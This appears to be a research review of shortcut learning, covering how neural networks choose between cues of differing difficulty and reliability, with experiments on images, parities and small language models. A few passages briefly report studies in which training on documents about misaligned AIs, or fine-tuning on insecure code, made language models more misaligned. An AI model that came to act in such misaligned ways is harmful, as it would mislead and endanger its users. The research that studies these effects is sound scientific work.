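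An automated research system did most of this work, following a human's designs. The post's author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author's biggest worry is how the passages were generated. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the result of any single contest.

A single strength per cue also can't explain every result, because which cue the model learned sometimes depended on how the cues were paired. The model learned mood when the training set contrasted confident, happy passages with hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the set contrasted confident, sad passages with hedged, happy ones. Such reversals were more common when the model represented the two cues in similar ways, but the researchers found no conclusive explanation.

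They also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker cue, and found that their number mattered rather than their share of the training set. In another experiment, they added one whole conflict cell, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, and held out the other. As with the coloured shapes, this rules out the pure language rule but not mixed rules such as "code in Spanish". The model classified the held-out cell by the intended cue in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the other cue was stronger by more than about 12.7 on the log-odds scale, mostly where the intended cue was safety-related, such as lying.

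### When the seed decides

When the two cues were similar in strength, the model used neither in about 40% of training runs and instead gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which cue the model learned.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, using 80 seeds per setting. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every training question. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move", and only the hierarchical rule produces a grammatical question.

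The rest of the training text contained sentences whose structure encouraged one rule or the other. When 10% of these encouraged the hierarchical rule, some seeds scored 80% to 100% on the test questions and others scored 0%, which means they followed the linear rule. Even when all of these sentences encouraged the hierarchical rule, some seeds learned the linear one. An average over seeds would hide the fact that different seeds learned different rules.

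Model size also affected the results. When 90% of the sentences encouraged the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

### What pretraining changes

These question-forming models show that other text in the training set can influence which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, 2026) tested whether text from an earlier stage of training has a similar effect. They trained small models on one language and then on English from which they had removed sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play", where another noun separates the subject from its verb. The remaining English fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun.

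The researchers varied whether the first language's text contained evidence for the subject rule. When both stages used English, this evidence raised accuracy on the main English test, where guessing gives 50%, from 56.0% to 61.5%. The gain was 1.7 percentage points when the first language was German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. When both stages used English but shared no vocabulary, the gain fell to 0.8 points. Earlier text can affect which rule the network uses, but here the effect was small and depended on shared words. The researchers also froze most of the network during the second stage, which may have helped preserve what it learned in the first.

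In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect with values. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The documents gave a reason for the same preferences used in fine-tuning, so they came close to stating the rule to be learned.

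Such effects may not last through further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model less aligned in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The stage of pretraining also matters. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints (saved stages of the same pretraining run) more misaligned and others slightly safer.

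A pretrained model's preference for a cue reflects its earlier training data as well as its architecture, and the difficulty of a cue can't be judged from the input alone. The word "the" is equally visible in a sentence whether a model has trained on 1 million words or 30 billion, but only the model trained on 30 billion usually ignored it as a cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) therefore measures how easily a small classifier can learn each cue from the pretrained model's activations.

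Different pretrained models can agree about which cues are strong. In the study of 37 cues, the ranking from Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with those from four other models, including Llama and OLMo models. The models may agree because some cues are harder than others for any model of this kind, or because they learned from much of the same web text. Separating these explanations would require training the same architecture on deliberately different text and repeating the contests.

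## Setting difficulty and reliability separately

A perfectly confounded training set can show that a network prefers colour to shape, but not by how much. To measure the preference, an experimenter can make colour less reliable, so that it agrees with the label in 95% of training images, then 90%, and so on until the network switches to shape. A network that switches at 99% had only a slight preference for colour, while one that still uses colour at 75% loses a lot of accuracy by doing so.

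To set difficulty and reliability separately, an experimenter must independently control a cue's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label in training, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this. A background, for example, often matches the label imperfectly and also fills most of the picture, so either its predictivity or its availability could explain why a network uses it. Most experimenters therefore work with artificial data.

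### An easy cue against a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen define a cue's difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract it. They use lists of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits carry an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a hard cue based on exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when two digits differ. Neither digit alone gives any information about the answer, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it.

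The hard cue agreed with the label in 90% of examples, while the easy cue agreed with it in 50% to 100%, depending on the setting. The researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, five times for each setting. They then tested how much the network used each cue by making the other cue unpredictive of the label.

When the easy cue was a weak predictor, the network relied on the hard one. By the time the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network preferred it, even though the hard cue was still right more often. If the two cues make errors independently, the best rule is to follow the hard cue whenever they disagree, which gives 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for following only the easy cue.

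The researchers could reliably decode the hard cue only from networks that used it, and non-linear decoders did little better. The networks that preferred the easy cue therefore probably never computed the XOR.

### When the simple cue is sometimes wrong

Shah and colleagues ran a similar test with their slab data. They made the linear coordinate noisy by placing 10% of the examples at random between −0.1 and 0.1, the gap that normally separates the classes. A cut at zero classifies half of these correctly by chance, so the linear coordinate alone allows 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 coordinates has seven slabs and allows 100%.

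Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached only 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on test data. When the researchers randomised the noisy coordinate, accuracy fell to about 50%. The same networks reached 100% when trained without that coordinate, so adding a simple but less reliable cue lowered their accuracy. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

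Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the noisy coordinate alone allows, so the networks must have fitted many of the exceptions in some other way. They can't have learned the slabs, because the slabs would have worked on the test data too, and they probably memorised individual examples instead.

The absence of memorisation may explain why *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. Its inputs are also lists of binary values. A complex function of one group of values determines the label, and a simpler function of another group agrees with the label at a rate the experimenter chooses. Even when the simpler function agreed with the label 99% of the time, a two-layer network eventually learned the complex function perfectly. The network received new examples at every step, so it could not memorise the exceptions to the simpler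 function. Those exceptions presumably kept producing errors until the network learned the complex function.

The simple cue still caused a long delay in learning the cue that determined the label. Qiu and colleagues found that the simple cue's reliability made little difference to the learning time up to a threshold, after which the time rose steeply. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the one that determined the label slowed learning substantially. An experimenter who stops training early could therefore mistake a delay for a permanent preference for the simple cue.

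### A generator with both dials

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, introduced the term availability and built a data generator that controls it separately from predictivity. The generator picks a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and then draws two hidden numbers, called latents. One latent, $z_s$, is the potential shortcut. The other, $z_c$, is the core cue, which is at least as predictive but less available. They follow a two-dimensional bell curve whose centre depends on the label:

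$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

Here $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the latents within a class. The best guess from a single latent is its sign, so the predictivity $\rho_i$ of cue $i$ is the probability that $z_i$ has the same sign as $y$. To get a chosen predictivity, the experimenter sets the mean to

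$$\mu_i = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i - 1),$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function. For a predictivity of 0.9, $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(0.8)$ is about 0.906, so the mean is about 1.28. For 0.99 it is about 2.33. A predictivity of 1 would require an infinite mean, so this generator can approach perfect confounding but never reach it. With both cues at 0.9 and $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$, the values used in the main experiments, the cues disagree in about 12% of examples.

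Availability has two settings. Amplification, $\alpha_i$, multiplies the latent before the generator places it along a random direction $w_i$ of length 1 in a space with 100 dimensions:

$$e_i = \alpha_i w_i z_i.$$

It stands for a stronger signal or for several copies of the same one. Nesting, $\eta_i$, passes $e_i$ through a random network with $\eta_i$ layers. The trained network must in effect undo these layers to recover the latent. The input is the sum of the two results. Neither setting changes how well the latent itself predicts the label.

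### Scoring reliance against the best possible classifier

When one cue is only slightly less reliable than the other, a good classifier should use both. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the optimal classifier for the same data. They test both on $n = 900$ probes, a grid of 30 values of $z_s$ by 30 values of $z_c$, and compute

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,j})\Big| - \Big|\sum_j \hat{y}_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,j})\Big| \right),$$

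where $\hat{y}_j$ is the classifier's decision on probe $j$. The score is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core cue and 0 for one that uses both equally. (This works only if the decisions are coded as 0 and 1. With −1 and +1, the scores would run from −2 to 2.) The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

A positive bias doesn't always mean that the network relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the core cue has 0.9, and $\sigma_{sc} = 0.6$, the optimal classifier gives the core latent about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that used both cues equally would have a reliance of 0 and a bias of about 0.67, because it would rely on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does.

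### What increased the bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the core cue was more predictive. The pattern was similar at within-class correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data, with the shortcut amplified 64 times and a predictivity of 0.85. With equally predictive cues and 32-fold amplification, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with linear units. A single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce the bias. In a smaller experiment with three runs per setting, networks also preferred a cue with no nesting to a more deeply nested one.

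Hermann and colleagues tested the same idea in pictures by drawing a circle and a square at random positions. One latent determined the circle's colour and the other determined the square's, so the two cues differed only in the shape and size of the coloured object. When the cues were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew from one to five times the base size. At four times the base size, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive.

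Size may therefore be one reason networks use backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. The network used the bird more when the researchers enlarged it, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the label, so they are good evidence that availability has an effect separate from predictivity.

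### Do linear networks escape?

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input changes the output for another, to explain the difference between linear and non-linear networks. They assume that one class forms a tight cluster at $A\mu$ and the other at $-A\mu$, where $A$ is a diagonal matrix of the amplifications $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $\mu$ is the vector of the two means.

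In a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs, and under this assumption it has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\langle A\mu, x\rangle}{\lVert A\mu\rVert^2}.$$

The learned function is $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(x)\,\phi(A\mu)$. The researchers then rescale the cues with a diagonal matrix $B$ and compare $f$ with $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\phi(x)\,\phi(BA\mu)$. For small changes in scale, $g$ is $f$ times a positive constant, so they stay perfectly aligned. By this measure, a linear network is equally insensitive to the availability of both cues.

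A ReLU network has a more complicated kernel, which they approximate with a quadratic. It has two patterns, one with the same value for $x$ and $-x$ and one with opposite values. Rescaling a cue changes the mixture of the two and therefore the shape of the learned function. They measure the sensitivity $\zeta_i$ to cue $i$ by differentiating the alignment repeatedly with respect to that cue's scale. The first eight derivatives are equally large for both cues. If $m_i = a_i\mu_i$ is the product of a cue's amplification and its mean, the ninth gives

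$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,(m_1 m_2)^8}{(m_1^2 + m_2^2)^9}\,(m_1^2 - m_2^2).$$

The sign depends only on the last bracket, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product. If the cues are equally predictive, this is always the amplified cue. The network would be more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core cue at 0.9 once the shortcut's relative amplification exceeded 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24.

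This argument overstates how equally linear networks use the two cues. For a conflict input with latents $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_2$, the linear function above has a value proportional to $m_1^2 - m_2^2$, the same bracket as in the ReLU result. The linear network therefore also gives the answer indicated by the cue with the larger product. The theorem shows that rescaling does not change the shape of the linear network's function, but not that the network uses both cues equally.

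A simpler explanation for why linear networks did well in the experiments is that the training examples were scattered and the cues sometimes disagreed, so only one linear function minimised the squared error. Multiplying a cue by 64 divides its best weight by 64. In a diagonal set where each cue has one fixed value per class, many combinations of weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent from very small weights converges to one that favours the amplified cue, so linear networks should not be expected to avoid the bias there.

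Lim and colleagues criticise the tight-cluster assumption for another reason. They show that when examples within a cluster vary, even a fully trained linear network gives more weight to directions associated with larger clusters. Suppose four clusters lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. Two contain 47.5% of the data each, and the other two contain 2.5% each. If the variance within each cluster is 1, their formula gives a large cluster's direction about 13 times the weight of a small one's. If the variance is 0.01, the ratio is only about 1.4. A linear network can therefore rely on a shortcut because most examples contain it, without any amplification.

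### Difficulty set by the length of a parity

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, uses parity functions to set difficulty. A cue is a string of $d$ binary digits, and its value depends on whether the sum of a hidden half of those digits is odd or even. The network must learn which digits count. An eight-digit string has 70 possible halves and a 16-digit string has 12,870, so a larger $d$ makes the cue harder to learn. To set the cue's predictivity, Paren selects a share of the examples and changes one of the digits that count in each, which reverses the parity.

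The experiments compare a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Transformers were relatively less sensitive to noise, and MLPs to length. Whether a short, noisy parity is easier to learn than a long, reliable one could therefore depend on the architecture.

When Paren put two parities in the same input, transformers and MLPs differed only slightly. One parity, the fixed cue, had eight digits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other varied in length and predictivity. Transformers were usually better at using the fixed cue when the varying cue was unreliable, and MLPs were usually better at using the varying cue when it was reliable but long. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better cue. The fixed cue was never perfectly predictive, so the experiment doesn't cover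 perfect confounding.

A further experiment trained an MLP and a transformer on data with five weak cues, each right 60% of the time, and one perfect cue. A majority vote of the five weak cues is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples and weak cues of four or six digits, neither network learned to use the perfect cue once it had ten or more digits. With weak cues of two digits, they failed only when the perfect cue had 14 digits. With unlimited new examples, the MLP improved but the transformer often got worse.

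The amount of training explains some of this. In 10,000 steps, the transformer learned a single 16-digit parity from 8,000 repeated examples, but when every example was new it failed on strings of more than ten digits. With 80,000 examples, it was at chance on an 18-digit parity with 10,000 steps but learned it perfectly with 100,000. Availability therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the architecture. The comparison between architectures is also not closely controlled, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate and more regularisation.

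### When a harder rule pays for itself

Marty and colleagues put difficulty and reliability on a common scale, measured in bits. As their formula for total cost implies, a harder rule costs more to describe but can save bits on every label it predicts better. If $L$ is the cost of a rule and $D$ is its average cost per label, the harder rule becomes cheaper overall when the number of training examples passes

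$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{D_{\text{easy}} - D_{\text{hard}}}.$$

For a cue that agrees with a two-valued label at rate $\rho$, the cost per label is $-\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$. Suppose a colour rule costs 500 bits, a shape rule costs 4,500 bits, and shape always predicts the label. The crossover then depends on how reliable colour is:

| Predictivity of colour | Cost per label, in bits | Examples needed before shape is cheaper |
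|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.811 | about 4,900 |
| 0.90 | 0.469 | about 8,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | about 49,500 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | about 351,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no number is enough |

In the last row, colour and shape are perfectly confounded, so the shape rule never offsets its extra 4,000 bits. If the formula is right, more diagonal data would never change which feature the network uses, but this is an inference, not a tested result.

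The inference assumes that the network can extract both cues equally well. The theory allows a network to learn a cue only partly, and some cues, such as badly written digits, may stay ambiguous however long it trains. If such cases meant that encoding the labels still took 0.01 bits per label with the easy cue, but none with the hard cue, the switch in this example would come at 400,000 examples. A diagonal set made from natural images could therefore show a late switch even though its labels are perfectly confounded.

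For the binary vectors, a cue with reliability 0.8 takes about 0.25 bits more per label than one with reliability 0.9, or 65 bits more over 256 examples. The network's preference for the easy cue fits the theory if the XOR rule takes at least 65 bits more to learn than the easy cue. With 10,000 examples, that difference would have to exceed about 2,500 bits, so repeating the experiment with more data would be an easy way to test the theory.

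More data does not always lead a network to use the cue the experimenter wants. In one of the coloured-digit experiments, the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. Large digits were red in half of the images and green in the other half, so colour alone did not predict the label. A strip of pixels at the edge indicated which colour code applied, but the network had to memorise 50 different patterns for each code. Networks relied mainly on the digit with moderate amounts of data, then switched to the strip and colour when there was enough data to make memorising the patterns worthwhile.

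### Does difficulty belong to the stimulus or the learner?

These researchers use the word "simple" for quite different quantities:

| Measure of difficulty | Used by | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of linear pieces | Shah and colleagues | stimulus |
| Smallest network that can extract the cue | Hermann and Lampinen | stimulus, for a given type of network |
| Amplification, nesting and pixel footprint | Hermann and colleagues | stimulus |
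| Length of the parity | Paren | stimulus |
| Computation needed to learn the cue by gradient training | Qiu and colleagues | learner |
| Decodability before training | Hermann and Lampinen | learner |
| Description length, from the learning curve | Marty and colleagues | learner |
| Alignment with the network's kernel | Lim and colleagues | learner and images together |

Kolmogorov complexity belongs to the stimulus, but the parameter counts that stand in for it belong to the learner.

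An experimenter can set the stimulus measures before training any network, but they don't guarantee that the cues will be equally hard for every network to learn. In Qiu and colleagues' data, two functions of the same degree can differ greatly in difficulty. The time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with the degree, but for a "staircase" function, whose simpler parts help the network learn the more complex ones, it grows only polynomially.

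The learner measures are closer to availability as defined here, but they need suitable data. Lim and colleagues score a cue by how well the labels it would assign match the patterns the network learns fastest. The score rose as they enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels. But every cue gets the same score on a diagonal set, so the experimenter has to measure the score on images where the cues vary independently.

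Some measures describe a whole trained model rather than a single cue. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, compare how strongly a CLIP model responds to coarse and fine detail in an image. They argue that measuring only how much the output changes can mislead, because a simple function with large outputs may look complex. When they made one model's activation functions smoother, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. The ratio could help compare two models' general tendencies, but it doesn't rank colour against shape.

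The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, is also part of the learner. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same two-layer network on the same data with gradient descent and with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Like the data in Shah and colleagues' theorem, these had one linear and one three-band coordinate, but the points were scattered. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the linear coordinate, while Adam produced a bent boundary that used both.

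Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weak early signal from the banded coordinate hardly changes the weights. The theoretical analysis covers a simplified version of Adam that uses only the gradient's sign and therefore moves every weight by the same amount, however weak the signal. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam learned the harder cue better than gradient descent did in the joined digit-and-photograph images and in Qiu and colleagues' binary data.

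Shah and colleagues saw extreme reliance on the simple cue with several optimisers, so using Adam does not always prevent it. One difference is that their simple cue was perfect in those experiments, while the scattered points left some errors that the second coordinate could correct. In the noisy slab experiment, where the simple cue was also imperfect, the search covered only settings of stochastic gradient descent, so the 95% ceiling might not hold for networks trained with Adam.

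## Hidden differences between the cues

A report that networks prefer colour to shape applies only to the specific colours and shapes in the experiment's images. The coloured region may have covered more pixels than the shape, or stayed in one place while the shape moved. Such differences can produce a preference even when both cues predict the label perfectly, and they are easy to miss because the experimenter didn't intend them.

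### Pixel area

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether the kind of cue still matters once its size is controlled. They drew ten small objects on a black background: circles in four colours, three shapes (a triangle, a square and a plus sign) and three textures (banded, blocky and wavy). Each image contained two objects, which gives 45 possible pairs. They divided the pairs into nine training sets of five classes, so that every object belonged to exactly one class in each set. For example, one class might contain a blue circle and a wavy patch, and either object alone would identify the class.

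They trained a ResNet-18 five times on each set, with 300 images per class, and tested it on all 45 pairs. In 40 of these, the two objects belonged to different classes. An object's preference score was the share of the images containing it that the network put in its class. (The test includes the trained pairs, so an object that the network ignored in every conflict would still score about 1 in 9.)

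The researchers gave each object a small, medium or large number of pixels, with at least one colour, one shape and one texture at each size. Preference rose with the number of pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest objects, the preferences reversed.

Wolff and Wolff conclude that the network has no strong preference among colour, shape and texture when size and noise are controlled. The reversal is good evidence that size can outweigh any such preference, but weaker evidence that no preference exists. Each kind of cue had only three or four examples, so differences between individual examples, such as a triangle and a plus sign, could hide a modest preference.

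With pixel counts held constant, they then made the blue circle a noisier cue in three ways. Shifting its hue at random from image to image lowered its score, and larger shifts lowered it more. Moving its hue towards green lowered the scores of both the blue and the green circle. Leaving it out of some of its class's training images also lowered its score. Wolff and Wolff summarise these results as

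$$\text{preference} = \text{signal} - \text{noise},$$

where signal is the pixel count and noise combines variation, overlap with other cues and unreliability. The formula gives the direction of each effect, but it has no common unit for pixels and shifts of hue, so it can't predict which of two given cues a network will use.

In these images, colour and shape belonged to separate objects. In the coloured objects of Hermann and Lampinen, one object carries both cues, so it is harder to say which cue is bigger. Colour fills the whole object, while most of the information about shape lies along its outline. Doubling an object's width quadruples the coloured area but only doubles the outline, so enlarging the objects could favour colour even there. (The circle-and-square experiment of Hermann and colleagues avoids this problem by using colour for both cues.)

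### Position and variety

Two cues can cover the same area and still differ in difficulty. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) drew both cues with 27 pixels. The first cue was a scatter of pixels, spread evenly over the image in one class, gathered in the centre in another and gathered in the corner in the third. The second was a set of three symbols at random positions. One, two or three of them were plus signs, depending on the class, and the rest were crosses.

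A fully connected network trained on both cues classified 96.17% of images correctly when only the scatter was present, but only 33.26%, which is chance, when only the symbols were present. The scatter was the slightly less reliable cue, since a network trained on it alone reached 99.25% and one trained on the symbols alone reached 100%.

Wolnitza and Dellen attribute the preference to the symbols being more abstract. A more specific explanation is that the class can be determined from where the scatter's pixels lie, which a fully connected network can detect by giving different weights to the centre and the corner. The symbols can appear anywhere, so the network has to recognise each one at every position and then count them. A convolutional network might show a weaker preference or the opposite one.

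A network can favor an even smaller cue over a large one if the smaller cue never varies. In an experiment that Wolff and Wolff repeated, each handwritten digit had a single pixel beside it, at a position that depended on the class. In the original version, accuracy fell to 13% on digits without the pixel, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Pixel area can't explain this, because a digit covers far more than one pixel.

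Wolff and Wolff suspected that the variety of the handwriting was responsible. They used another network's internal representation to choose the most typical digits of each class, then built training sets from only these digits, repeating them to fill the sets. As the variety fell, the network became better at classifying digits without the pixel and worse at classifying the pixel without a digit. At intermediate levels it was accurate when both cues were present but not with either one alone, perhaps because it had learned a combination of the two. Typical digits are probably also clearer, so reduced variety may not be the only reason for the change.

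### Texture that fills the background

Texture often has an advantage in both area and contrast. In the best-known images with conflicting shape and texture, a stylisation program paints the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. (Stylisation also lets each cue leak into the other.)

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded this background to white in six steps while leaving the texture inside the object intact. They showed each network an image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. They counted a trial as a shape choice if the network's activations for the first image were closer to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match. This method also works for networks that have never learned labels.

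With the full background, a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs chose shape in 2% of trials. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. On a white background, the ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, and the vision transformers chose it in 70% to 80% of trials.

An untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape fairly strongly, which suggested another hidden difference. The shape was in exactly the same place in the two images that shared it, so their pixels overlapped. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size from 20% to 100% of the original. All the networks still chose shape more often than chance.

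A third experiment, which combined 16 new shapes with 16 new textures, gave less uniform results. The networks chose shape less often overall, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. When the objects were at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 fell to about chance, while the trained one still chose shape more often. The untrained network is a useful baseline because a network can't have learned a preference it had before training.

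Wolff and Wolff made similar changes to the same stylised images, but scored a trained ResNet-50 by its answers. They report the shape-bias ratio and the share of images that the network classified by either cue. Multiplying the two gives the share of all images classified by shape:

| Test images | Shape-bias ratio | Classified by shape | Classified by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 21.4% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
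| white background | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| white background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| white background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

The network's weights were the same in every row, so the change from a texture preference to a shape preference came entirely from the test images. In the last row, the network recognised fewer shapes, but the ratio still rose because the network recognised even fewer textures.

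Changing a cue's contrast does not always change which cue a classifier prefers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* laid textures of varying strength over photographs and trained simple classifiers on the activations of fixed networks. When the texture predicted the label perfectly, raising its strength from 0.15 to 0.50 increased the share of texture answers on conflict images from 60.3% to 90.3%. Even the faintest texture was preferred to the object, which only 28.2% of answers followed.

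### Texture drawn over colour

Two cues can also interfere when they share pixels. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) studied how networks learn to name objects by shape, using coloured polygons with photographed textures. When they drew the texture over the colours, even a network with random weights treated objects of the same shape as the most similar. This may be because the texture disrupted the colours inside the object but left its outline against the white background intact.

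They therefore put the texture in a fourth input channel, separate from red, green and blue. An untrained convolutional network then chose the colour match in 42% of trials, the shape match in 38% and the texture match in 20%, compared with a third each for an even split. The separate channel removed shape's initial advantage but left texture at a disadvantage. In a simpler version that used a pattern of 20 binary digits for each cue, the choices before training were almost equal, at 35% for shape, 33% for colour and 32% for texture.

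Colour was easier to learn than shape, even though the two started from similar levels. Feinman and Lake said a network had acquired a preference if it chose the right match for entirely new objects in at least 70% of trials. The convolutional network reached this threshold for colour after training on six images, three from each of two categories. For shape, the smallest training sets they report as sufficient had 48 images.

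### Rotation, copies, padding and unlabelled cues

Rotation makes shape more variable without affecting colour. With Hermann and Lampinen's rotated objects, a network had to recognise a triangle at many angles but could recognise red from the same pixel values every time. Too much rotation can destroy a cue, as Wolnitza and Dellen's plus signs would become crosses if turned by 45 degrees.

A network trained by gradient descent learns a cue faster when the input contains redundant copies of it. The digits that Shah and colleagues joined to photographs had three identical colour channels. The weights for these channels receive identical gradients, so if the channels feed into the same layer, their combined effect grows three times as fast as one channel's. A photograph's colour channels are usually similar too, which limits the digit's advantage. The repeated small letters in Navon figures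 are a clearer example of redundancy.

The black padding also gave each digit an empty margin, while the photograph filled its half of the image up to the edges.

The joined images also contain an unlabelled cue, brightness. A handwritten 0 usually has much more ink than a 1, so a network could separate the two classes by brightness without recognising either digit. Shape can also affect brightness, because a triangle covers half as many pixels as a square of the same width and height. Unlabelled cues are harder to find in photographs of faces, where Scimeca and colleagues suspected one but could not identify it.

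An experimenter who suspects that a particular unlabelled cue is affecting the results can remove it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* checked whether its texture results came from the textures' colours. With grey textures that predicted the label perfectly, accuracy on conflict images was only 2.6%, and with random colours in each image it was 4.6%. The classifiers therefore didn't need a link between colour and class to rely on texture.

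Most of these differences have a direct remedy, though it often creates a new difference:

| Difference | Direct remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel area | give both cues the same number of pixels | their widths or outlines then differ |
| Contrast | test several strengths of each cue | a faint cue may become unreadable |
| Position | place both cues at random | architectures differ in how well they handle movement |
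| Rotation | rotate both cues | colour has no angle |
| Variety within a class | use equally varied examples | variety in hue and in handwriting have no common unit |
| Redundant copies | show each cue once | a texture consists of repeated elements |
| Padding | give both cues the same margin | a smaller photograph loses detail |
| Unlabelled cues | remove or randomise them | the experimenter has to think of them first |

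### Matching the cues by learning speed

An experimenter can train separate networks on each cue alone and adjust the images until both cues take equally long to learn, rather than matching one property at a time. Learning time reflects the combined effect of area, position and any other differences, including ones nobody has noticed.

Two cues of equal area can take very different amounts of training to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen's networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter and about 849 to learn the symbols. To match the cues in learning time, the experimenter could make the scatters harder to tell apart or restrict where the symbols appear.

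A match of this kind holds only for one architecture, optimiser and amount of data. It also depends on the stopping rule, since a network may reach 90% accuracy sooner with one cue but 99% sooner with the other. Comparing whole learning curves is therefore better. Learning speed can also change when the cues appear together. With both cues present, Wolnitza and Dellen's networks stopped after about 46 passes, at 97.46% accuracy, lower than with either cue alone.

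With pretrained networks, experimenters can match the cues by how well the network recognises them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of shape and texture images from categories that people and networks could identify easily. Networks trained on photographs averaged 46% accuracy on the shapes and 63% on the textures, compared with 4% and 21% on the older stylised images. Textures were still easier to recognise. The set also takes its shapes and textures from different categories, such as clocks and strawberries, so the choice of categories could influence the comparison.

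### Reassigning pairs and changing the images

A particular pairing can be misleading even if the cues are well matched overall. If triangles are always red and squares are always blue, a network may favour colour because red and blue are easy to separate, or because triangles and squares look alike at low resolution. Hermann and Lampinen assigned colours to shapes at random. Repeating the experiment with new assignments shows whether the result depends on the particular pairing, but it doesn't remove any general difference between colour and shape.

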